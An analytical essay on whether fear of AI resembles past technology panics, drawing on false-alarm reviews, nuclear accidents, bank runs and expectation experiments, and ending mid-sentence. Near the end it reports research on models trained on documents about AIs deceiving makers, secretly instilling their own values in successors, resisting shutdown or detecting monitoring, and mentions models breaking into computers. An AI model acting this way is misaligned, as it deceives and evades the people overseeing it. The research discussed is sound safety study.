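A technology panic is, by definition, fear out of proportion to the harm, so saying that past panics were exaggerated is as uninformative as saying that past false alarms were false. The argument "past panics were wrong, so this one is wrong" works only if fear of AI is a panic, which is what people disagree about.

Warnings that prove right appear on other lists, not on lists of technology panics. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Public health experts objected to lead in petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in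 1987 to cut production of the gases. Slides from CHE (2013), an American network on health and the environment, cite a United Nations estimate that limiting these gases avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

Warnings that proved right are not usually remembered as panics. If a historian collected 100 old warnings, 60 of which were right, and labelled the other 40 "panics", a reader who saw only those 40 would conclude that warnings are always wrong.

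The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which has a chapter on lead in petrol, could encourage the opposite mistake. In every case in the first volume, from 2001, people had ignored a warning that proved right, so a reader who knew only that volume might believe every warning.

The historical record is even less useful for judging the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to consult it will find that no such extinction has happened. This problem is smaller for civilisational collapse, which can leave survivors to write about it. No modern technology has yet caused a lasting collapse, which is some evidence that technologies rarely do, but this record covers only a couple of centuries and includes no machine that could plan.

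### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency's second volume tries to correct its own bias by including Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which looks for cases where governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 alleged examples, most of them from only four works on health scares and overregulation. They checked each example against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against published studies when there was no such review.

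To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. Only four cases passed. Counting the entries in their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
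| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no government action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Lists of supposedly groundless scares included ozone loss, global warming and asbestos in schools. Someone who used such a list in the 1990s to argue that feared dangers are imaginary would have been citing real ones as evidence.

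However, 4 out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of warnings and more than a third were undecided. Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For example, they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while American regulators regard it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced" goes further than this evidence allows.

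The review's definition of a false alarm also leaves out much of the relevant harm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was false, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed it. The review doesn't count this as a false alarm, because governments kept recommending the vaccine. It also excludes cases in which a company withdrew a safe product for fear of lawsuits. So the review can show that governments seldom regulate imaginary dangers, but it can't show how often believing in them does harm. Even so, if all 11 alarms without government action were groundless, real risks would still outnumber false alarms on the list by 28 to 15.

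The four cases that passed had little in common. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, through a process that appears not to matter in people. They were also slow to allow food to be irradiated to kill bacteria. In 1971 the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it feared that a crop disease would return. The disease did return, but it did far less damage than in 1970.

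The swine flu case was the deadliest. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. In financial terms alone, a vaccine that prevented another such loss was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%.

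The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. This meets the conditions for harm from a false belief, because officials acted on their expectation of a pandemic and some people fell ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Yet Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

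The officials might still have done less damage. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but the committee never openly discussed the idea. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. Two studies later suggested the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. The avoidable mistake was to treat the forecast as settled after new evidence had arrived.

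### How AI compares with the earlier alarms

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five marks of a moral panic give a way to set AI beside the older cases.

| Mark | Comic books, 1954 | Year 2000 bug | AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | High among parents and politicians | High among governments and companies | High in polls |
| Hostility | Towards publishers | Little | Towards AI companies, some of which issue the warnings |
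| Consensus | Wide | Wide about the fault, less so about its effects | Most Americans see some danger, but experts disagree |
| Disproportion | Probably | Disputed | Unknown |
| Volatility | Faded as television spread | Ended on a known date | Attention jumped, but the belief is at least three years old |

The fear of AI has little in common with the fear of comics. In the media panics, adults worried about children and seldom about themselves. Orben quotes the remark that the critics were "interestingly immune" to the effects they described. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, warns that AI might kill everyone, including himself. Orben's cycle fits worries about teenagers who spend all night talking to chatbots far better, and her work is a good reason to ask for careful evidence for those worries.

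Whatever the AI companies' motives, comics and television are poor precedents for AI, partly because many of the people warning about AI make it. Comic publishers did not tell Congress that comics might destroy the country, and Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists to cast doubt on real risks.

The Year 2000 bug is a closer match to AI, because the people who built the systems also raised the alarm, and some of them earned money from it. They were right that the fault existed. The people who went on to predict general collapse were wrong, partly because they underestimated how easily a shop or a government office could carry on with a broken computer. If AI follows that pattern, its makers will be more reliable about what their systems can do than about how well everyone else will cope. It may not follow the pattern, because an AI system might resist people's attempts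 to repair it, which the faulty computers in 1999 did not do.

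## Population studies: fear of radiation and runs on sound banks

Nuclear accidents and bank runs leave better records than most scares. After the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, physicists measured how much radiation reached people, and governments kept counting births and deaths. Banks record every withdrawal. Researchers can therefore try to separate the harm done by people's reactions from the harm done by the danger itself.

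Radiation is dangerous at high doses. It made workers at Chernobyl acutely ill, and it can cause cancer years later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* cites a 5% risk of fatal cancer for each sievert, the unit of dose. Safety planners assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. On that assumption, a dose of 1 millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) gives about one person in 20,000 a fatal cancer. Someone who fears such a dose may be greatly overestimating the danger, but the danger is real, unlike the Martians that the listeners feared.

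### Pregnancies after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout drifted across Europe. In Greece the radiation dose stayed below 1 millisievert, while most estimates of the lowest dose that could cause malformations in an embryo ranged from 10 to 50 millisieverts.

Even so, some Greek women seem to have ended pregnancies they wanted. The best-known study is a letter to the *British Medical Journal* by Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues (1987), *The victims of chernobyl in Greece*. *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2013) reports that more pregnant women chose abortion in the month after the accident, and that births fell sharply in January 1987. The estimate that women ended 23% of early pregnancies is based on that fall in births.

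The 23% is based on missing births, and births can fall for reasons other than abortion. Babies born in January 1987 were conceived between about 10 April and 10 May 1986, so couples who put off having a child after hearing the news would also have lowered the total. Körblein (2021), in *Reduction in live births in Japan*, lists Sweden, Norway and Hungary among the countries where births dipped early in 1987, but Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports no rise in abortions in any of the three.

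Most Italian couples who feared radiation from Chernobyl apparently just postponed pregnancy. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that births fell by 7.2% in February 1987 and then rose by 4.8% in April to June. The total for the half-year was 264,241, slightly more than the 263,659 expected. The Japanese ministry also gives an estimate of 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day in Italy for five months, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in all. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a normal number of births for the half-year, unless other couples had several thousand extra babies.

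The main objection to the Greek study is that Greece legalised abortion in 1986. Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986*, checked the records of fifteen affected European countries and found a significant rise in only two, Greece and Slovakia, which both legalised abortion that year. When abortion becomes legal, the recorded number can rise simply because doctors start reporting operations they used to hide. Melikhova found no significant rise in Soviet Ukraine or Belarus, even in the most contaminated regions, and concluded that any abortions due to fear were too few to detect.

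That conclusion goes a little too far. A new law could explain a rise in recorded abortions, but it less easily explains a sudden drop in births nine months after the accident. Comparing whole years can also hide a rise that lasted only a few weeks. In Denmark, which had not recently changed its law, abortions increased in the months after the accident, especially where the most fallout landed. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) argues that anxiety therefore killed more Danish fetuses than radiation did, though the Japanese ministry calls the increase slight. Fear probably led some women in both countries to end wanted pregnancies, but the 23% figure is too unreliable to show how many.

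By contrast, *Study Protocol for the Fukushima Health Management Survey* reports no significant rise in abortions in Fukushima after the nuclear accident, although average doses in the prefecture were higher than in Greece.

### The evacuation of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three of its reactors melted down over the next few days. The authorities evacuated the surrounding area. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, cite a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and compare it with a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill 130 people.

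The 130 deaths are a forecast for an accident in which people did leave, so the figure doesn't show that they should have stayed at home. To judge the evacuation, we would need to know how many would have died if they had stayed, and how many of the 1,232 would have lived if officials had moved them more carefully.

Officials also had to decide while the reactors were still melting, before they could know how bad the accident would be. Körblein notes that radiation at the Fukushima health office jumped within hours to more than 20 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) an hour, over 200 times the normal level. Anyone exposed to that for a whole year would have received about 175 millisieverts, which carries a nearly 1 in 100 risk of fatal cancer. The level later fell, and average doses in the prefecture were 1.0 to 4.3 millisieverts in the first year.

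So some evacuation was reasonable, and the deaths it caused are mostly like those in the burning theatre, where people died while fleeing a real danger. The case for blaming a mistaken belief is stronger for deaths among people who stayed away long after measurements had shown their own town was fairly safe, but the count of 1,232 does not separate those deaths from the others.

Körblein thinks radiation did more harm than this. Births in the prefectures around the plant were 9.1% below the expected number in December 2011, and the drop was largest where doses were highest. He suggests that radiation killed embryos in the first days after conception. But the areas with the highest doses were also close to the earthquake and tsunami. Babies born there in December would have been conceived in the weeks just after the disaster, when many couples may have been too preoccupied to try to conceive.

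### Colder homes in Japan

All of Japan's other reactors had also stopped by May 2012. The power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, which cost more. Neidell and colleagues studied whether higher electricity prices made people heat their homes less, and whether some died as a result.

Neidell and colleagues could test this because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had drawn 28% of its power from reactors, and by 15% in Chugoku, which had drawn 3%. Using monthly figures from 21 large cities, they estimated that a 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%. People cut back more in winter than in summer.

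The study also found that each hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. When electricity was 10% more expensive, each freezing hour raised the death rate by about 0.01 percentage points more. The effect appeared in deaths from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to aggravate, but not in deaths from lung disease.

In the 21 cities, this came to 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28% of Japan's people, so Neidell and colleagues scaled the figure up to more than 4,500 for the whole country. That assumes people elsewhere had the same weather and reacted to prices in the same way. The spending figures leave out people who live alone, so the study shows little about how they responded.

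A bigger problem is that the reactor closures caused only part of the price rise. Oil went above $100 a barrel in 2012, mainly because of political instability in the Middle East. Okinawa had no nuclear power, and its prices still rose by 14%. It burned almost only coal and oil, so expensive fuel affected it more than other regions, but some of the increase elsewhere would have happened even with every reactor running. Neidell and colleagues count the deaths from the full increase, so their total overstates the deaths the closures caused through higher prices, but they leave out deaths from the smoke of the extra coal and oil.

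It was reasonable to close Japan's reactors at first, because a tsunami had just wrecked one plant and engineers needed to check whether others had the same weakness. But apart from two reactors that ran for about a year from July 2012, all stayed shut until August 2015. The precaution rule requires weighing the danger against the harm the precaution does, and that harm grew with each winter of expensive electricity.

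### Germany closes its reactors

The accident also led the German government to shut almost half of the country's nuclear plants immediately and decide to close the rest by 2022, although Germany had had no accident of its own.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of that from deaths due to air pollution. Using hourly records from power stations and a machine-learning model, they found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap left by the closures. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

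That was a working paper. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2022, they put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the 1,100 deaths may be too high as well. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worth it.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated these deaths from the extra pollution, rather than counting them individually, and then converted them into money. In the working paper, each death accounts for at least $7.6 million of the cost, so a lower value per life would give a smaller total.

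Another objection is that Germany might have closed many of these plants anyway. It passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and only extended the reactors' lives in 2010, a few months before the tsunami. If a later government would have cancelled the extension, the fear after Fukushima brought the closures forward but didn't cause all of them. The government could also have replaced the reactors with something cleaner than coal.

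It is also hard to say how much of the decision rested on a false belief. Some people oppose nuclear power because they don't want to leave radioactive waste to their descendants, not because they have misjudged the chance of a meltdown. But the working paper found that even the largest estimates of the savings on waste and accidents were far below $12 billion. Jarvis and colleagues think psychological biases probably played a part, but their data are about power stations and cannot show what voters or ministers believed.

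### A run on a sound bank in Gujarat

In March 2001 the largest cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed. It had lent stockbrokers the equivalent of nearly 80% of its deposits, in breach of the central bank's rules, and some major brokers could not pay their debts. Customers then queued to withdraw their money from a much smaller cooperative bank in the same city. The small bank had almost no dealings with the failed one and no money in the stock market.

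For *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) obtained the small bank's records, including the time of each withdrawal. Over three days, 307 of its 10,691 customers with ordinary accounts took out more than three quarters of their money. Another 249 of the 4,574 with fixed-term deposits cashed in at least part of them, despite a penalty.

Customers whose deposits exceeded the insurance limit were more likely to run. Deposit insurance covered each customer for up to 100,000 rupees, or about $2,500. Of the 116 ordinary account holders who had more than that, 41 (35%) ran, compared with 2.5% of the others. Insured customers still had some reason to worry, because claims took a long time and customers of a failing bank could usually withdraw no more than 1,000 rupees while they waited.

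The records also show how the run spread. New customers needed an introduction from an existing customer to open an account, so Iyer and Puri could see who knew whom. Customers were more likely to run if their neighbours or other people with the same introducer had already done so. When two people with the same introducer ran, they withdrew their money one straight after the other about 35% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

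Iyer and Puri also used a method from the study of infectious diseases to estimate that a customer who had contact with a neighbour who had run had a 6% chance of running, compared with 2.8% for a customer without such contact. Neighbours may resemble each other in other ways, so they surveyed 282 customers about age, education and wealth. After they allowed for these differences, the effect of introducers remained, but the effect of neighbours became less certain.

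Education and wealth made no clear difference to who ran. Customers who had held their accounts for longer were less likely to run, and so were those who had borrowed from the bank. Sixty-one people had fixed-term deposits above the insurance limit and a current or past loan in the household, and none of them ran.

Borrowers may have stayed because they hoped the bank would cancel their debt against their savings if it failed, but people who had already repaid their loans also tended to stay. Borrowers were probably not just calmer people, because customers who took out their first loan after the run were not clearly less likely to have joined it. Dealing with the bank seems to have made borrowers trust it more, or given them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

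The records can't show what each person in the queue was thinking. Everyone in the survey named trust in the bank as an important factor. But as in Diamond's model, someone who knew the bank was sound could still have joined the queue because they expected others to.

The run stopped by itself, without help from the central bank, and the bank survived, so the fear did not become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But most of the money withdrawn did not come back. After six months, only 6.5% of the ordinary account holders who had run had more in their accounts than before. Iyer and Puri think this may have forced the bank to lend less, which would have hurt small borrowers, though they did not measure that.

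### How far these harms are from collapse

About 1.25 million people a year were dying in Japan at the time, and about 900,000 in Germany. Even if the highest estimates are right, more expensive electricity and dirtier air accounted for roughly one death in a thousand in each country. That is a lot of people, and in nearly every case nobody knew that a decision about reactors had contributed, but neither society came close to breaking down.

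Japan came closest to giving up something it depended on. Reactors had supplied over 30% of its electricity, and it lost that entire supply in 14 months. It coped because it had idle old fossil-fuel plants and could buy fuel abroad, at an extra cost of about 0.65% of GDP a year. A country with no spare plants and no money for fuel would have faced long blackouts.

The depositors who ran on banks in Gujarat could also move their money to government-owned banks. In the survey, 85% said they would put their money in one, and deposits at those banks rose that spring. No other bank in the state failed during the runs. If people had distrusted the government banks too, the money would have left the banking system, and businesses across the state could have lost their credit.

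## Experiments that plant an expectation in people or in language models

The Gujarat bank's records show who withdrew money, but not what anyone believed. Experimenters can test the effect of a false belief by giving it to one group of people but not another, and keeping everything else the same. If the groups then behave differently, the belief is probably the cause. Ethical researchers wouldn't plant a belief that could ruin people, so these experiments mostly involve songs, school tests and word puzzles.

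### A music chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, set up an online music market with 12,207 participants, who could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could not see other people's choices, so their downloads showed how appealing each song was by itself. Others saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

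In two of these markets, the researchers then reversed the chart without changing the songs themselves. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the false chart as a whole did not come true. The false beliefs about popularity also did a very small harm by reducing the total number of downloads, perhaps because visitors who started at the top of the list came to the worst songs first.

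The sociologist van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the downloads and came to a more hopeful conclusion. In 20 of the 24 swaps, a worse song had taken a better one's place, and in all 20 the better song gained ground. Even the song that fell from first place to last caught up with the one that replaced it. Among the second half of visitors, it had 99 downloads to its replacement's 58 in one market, and 75 to 74 in the other.

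Both accounts can be right. A bad song can get far more downloads than it would have on its own, even as its lead slowly shrinks. The experiment ended before anyone could see how far the lead would shrink.

A false lead lasts only if people follow the crowd very closely. Van de Rijt gives the example of an option that 15% of people would choose if left alone, but that 95% of early choosers happened to pick. If the next group settles halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the option's overall share falls to 75%. Then 45% of the following group choose it, and its share keeps falling towards 15%. To hold its lead, the option would need at least 95% of newcomers to choose it.

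To see whether this happens in practice, he asked 5,068 people seven questions, each with two possible answers, on subjects such as wallpaper, modern art and environmental proposals. Without information about other people's answers, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular answer. He then showed most participants a false count in which about 93% of earlier people had chosen that answer. About half of the first 100 people chose it too. By the end, most people had chosen the other answer to each question.

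In this experiment, the correct choice is whichever one people would make without seeing a count. If most people overestimate a danger when they think about it on their own, the same process would bring a crowd back to that overestimate.

People also need to see the alternative. In another version, participants saw only the answers two earlier participants had chosen, and if those two agreed, the computer made the choice for them. The false favourite then kept its majority on two of the seven questions. Someone who hears only one opinion about AI from friends and the news is in a similar position. Van de Rijt points out that bank runs are another exception, because other people's withdrawals change what each depositor should do.

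The crowd seems to influence people more when they have little other evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another, and the answer was obvious. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, they agreed 37% of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, this fell to 9%. In a later experiment, people had to guess which of two urns a ball came from, and each saw only one ball. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of people guessed wrong too. The question of whether AI will overpower us is more like the urn experiment, because nobody can check the answer by looking.

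A forecast can change people's behaviour even when they act alone. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon that could burst. Messages saying that the odds might get better or worse changed how much risk people took and how much they earned, even though the odds stayed the same after every message.

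### What teachers expect of their pupils

In a study published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told teachers that some of their pupils were "late bloomers" whose IQs would rise dramatically that school year. They had picked these children at random, but by the end of the year the children's IQs had risen more than their classmates' had, especially in the early grades. The study became a famous example of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

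Some of the scores are hard to believe. One child's IQ apparently rose from 17 to 110 and another's from 133 to 202. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, notes that the difference between the late bloomers and their classmates disappears if we leave out the five strangest cases. Over the next ten years, about a third of the studies that looked for similar effects, in classrooms and elsewhere, found one. That is a low rate for a famous result, but higher than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

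Researchers have also studied expectations that teachers formed for themselves. These predict pupils' later results quite well, but mostly because the teachers are right. Jussim attributes two thirds to three quarters of the connection to accuracy and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), a review he wrote with Kent Harber, concluded that these self-fulfilling effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up, but that they may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups.

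Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, found a small effect of teachers' expectations in the records of North Carolina's public schools. Teachers there rate each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-point scale. A high rating might only mean that the pupil is good, so Hill and Jones measured how optimistic each teacher had been about pupils in other years. They then tracked individual children who moved between more and less optimistic teachers.

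A one-point increase in a teacher's expectation raised a pupil's test score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile in the state to about the 53rd. The tests were multiple choice, so teachers could not have produced the gain by marking generously. Hill and Jones found no sign that the gain lasted into later years.

A small average effect can hide large effects in some classrooms. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports that teachers who were highly biased by stereotypes did a lot of harm to pupils' results. But Rubie-Davies and Hattie found only three researchers who had systematically studied such differences between teachers.

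Teachers' mistaken expectations probably do less harm because teachers keep getting evidence about their pupils. Experimenters find it much harder to mislead teachers late in the year, when they know their pupils, and planted expectations have larger effects among teachers who are slow to change their minds. A false belief about what a chatbot can do should be easier to correct than one about whether AI will take over, because people use chatbots every day and can see what they do.

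### Symptoms without a signal

A *nocebo effect* is a real symptom or worse performance caused by expecting harm. It is the opposite of a placebo effect, in which someone feels better after taking a pill with no active ingredient.

Some people say that mobile phone signals give them headaches. In 2006 James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London published an experiment with 60 of these people and 60 others. Each person sat through sessions with a real phone signal and sessions with a sham one, without knowing which was which. Their headaches got worse by about the same amount in both. Of the people who considered themselves sensitive, 60% thought the signal was on during the real sessions, and 63% thought so during the sham sessions.

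This is good evidence that the signals were not causing the headaches. It is weaker evidence that the belief caused them, because the participants already believed this before the study, and some may have had headaches for other reasons.

Some people who live near wind turbines blame them for headaches and dizziness, and suspect infrasound, which is sound too low to hear. In an experiment published in 2014, Fiona Crichton and colleagues at the University of Auckland planted this belief in half of their 54 volunteers by showing them material suggesting that infrasound causes such symptoms. The other half saw material suggesting that it does not. Everyone then sat through ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence that they thought was infrasound.

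The people who had seen the warnings reported more and stronger symptoms during both sessions. The others reported no change in either. So the symptoms came from the warning rather than the infrasound, at least over ten minutes. Some volunteers may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and a brief headache in a laboratory is much milder than a serious illness.

### An AI that was not there

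Two research groups have run similar experiments on beliefs about AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles by unscrambling letters. They told some participants that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and the webcam recorded nothing.

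They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and used the results of 255. Each person was given the webcam story, a simpler story in which the difficulty depended on their mistakes, or no help. The simpler story made people expect to do better, but the webcam story had no clear effect on their expectations. People solved about 71% of the puzzles with the simpler story, 68% with the webcam story and 71% with no help, differences small enough to be due to chance.

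The second experiment used the results of 75 of its 100 participants. This time everyone worked on 40 puzzles with the pretend webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, but solved almost exactly the same number either way. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with it.

People who expected a bigger benefit from the AI did tend to improve more. Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for a real effect on performance, but practice could also explain it. Someone who got better with practice may have both expected to do better and scored higher in whichever half came second.

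Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce a nocebo effect as well. They analysed the results of 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that an AI that adjusted the pace of the task had helped earlier users. The others read that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was unreliable and risky. Each person then did 200 rounds with the AI supposedly on and 200 with it off, though there was again no AI.

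People who had read the negative description still expected the AI to help. Across both groups, participants reacted 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. People may concentrate a little harder when they think a machine is monitoring them.

| | Right answers people estimated | Right answers they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, pretend AI on | 24.4 of 40 | 24.5 |
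| Kosch and colleagues, no AI | 21.1 of 40 | 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues, pretend AI on | 142 of 200 | about 180 |
| Kloft and colleagues, pretend AI off | 130 of 200 | about 179 |

In both experiments, the belief changed people's estimates far more than their results. Only 27 of the 64 people in the letter experiment fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task, so a more convincing story might have had a larger effect.

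Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to another group online, and 90 people gave usable answers about what they expected. Participants who could continue without passing a quiz on the description expected to get more answers right with the AI than without it. Those who had to pass the quiz first did not, although they still expected to be faster and to do better overall with the AI.

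Dennett wanted advertisements to list a system's known shortcomings, but these results suggest that such warnings may not prevent overtrust. People may keep their high opinion of an AI even after reading that it makes users worse, or after using one that does nothing. The mistake did them no harm here because the pretend AI made no decisions, but it could do great harm if people let a real system decide something important and it was wrong.

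### Teaching language models what to expect of AI

In pretraining, language models learn to predict the next piece of text in documents people have written, including documents about AI. If most of the AIs in those documents lie to their makers or resist being switched off, a model playing an AI assistant might do the same, and writing about dangerous AI would then help to make real systems dangerous.

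Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They began by having Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios based on texts about AI safety. In each scenario, an AI must choose between two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what people intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the new system the goals its developers chose or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

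The *misalignment score* is the percentage of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. The researchers averaged it over eight ways of laying out each question, including both orders of the answers. A model that chose at random would score 50%.

They then had other AI models write millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AIs facing 2,671 of the scenarios. The AI behaves well in some documents and badly in others. They left out the remaining 1,503 scenarios to check whether a model had learned something general or only the answers to particular questions.

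Finally, they trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text after a filter had removed stories about wicked machines and most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% of new documents mixed in, using the ones about bad behaviour for one model and the ones about good behaviour for the other.

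| What the model read | Score on scenarios the documents covered | Score on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour made a very large difference, including on scenarios they did not cover. Documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, raising the score by six points on the scenarios they covered and leaving it unchanged on the others. Even with that increase, the model chose the bad action only about half the time.

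The filtered model provides better evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm, since removing that writing cut the score by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. But the filter took out about 9% of the documents, which included many kinds of text, so we can't tell whether the harm came from safety research, newspaper articles or novels.

### After further training

After pretraining and before releasing a model, companies train it on examples of good answers and on pairs of answers in which one is better. This stage is called post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again.

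With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text scored 34%, and the one also pretrained on text about good behaviour scored 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so pretraining still had an effect, though a weaker one.

The model trained on documents about bad behaviour now scored lower than the one trained only on ordinary text, possibly because a model that has seen many examples of bad behaviour can more easily learn to avoid it. But when the researchers added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, the higher score persisted after post-training.

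The models' general abilities changed little. After reading about good behaviour, they averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven standard tests. The documents therefore affected the models' choice of actions more than their abilities.

The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answer in a quiz might still do something reckless during a long task, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real computers. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each mixture of text, so an effect as small as six points might not appear in a second run. Training on text about good behaviour also did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when later training taught it one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

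### Whether to stop writing about AI risk

The experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* gives little support for the idea that people should stop publishing warnings about AI, though readers could easily draw that conclusion from the subtitle, which says that discussion of AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". Extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect at most, and adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

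Many of the good examples also describe the danger. In them, an AI often considers lying or seizing power, sees why it might be tempting, and decides against it. The researchers think this may be why these documents worked better than the filter, which left a model with little information about the temptations. If they are right, a model can learn from a frank account of a risk, as long as it is also given examples of an AI handling the situation well.

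Developers are in a better position than authors to deal with the problem. An author who stays silent keeps one article out of billions of pages of training data, and loses the chance to warn the people who could fix the problem. A developer can add good examples to the training data. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a company would not have to restart pretraining.

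Some texts may still be worth keeping out of the training data. For example, a detailed description of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help a later model work out when someone is watching. Developers can remove that description from the training data while leaving it available to people.

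## Experiments with warnings about AI and disinformation

Critics worry about how articles about AI risk affect human readers. They complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and that alarm leads people to support drastic measures or lose faith in democracy. Researchers have tested both claims by showing a warning to some people and not to others, as Crichton did with infrasound.

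### Headlines about the end of humanity

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

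The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, as if about one reader in four had moved up by one point.

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

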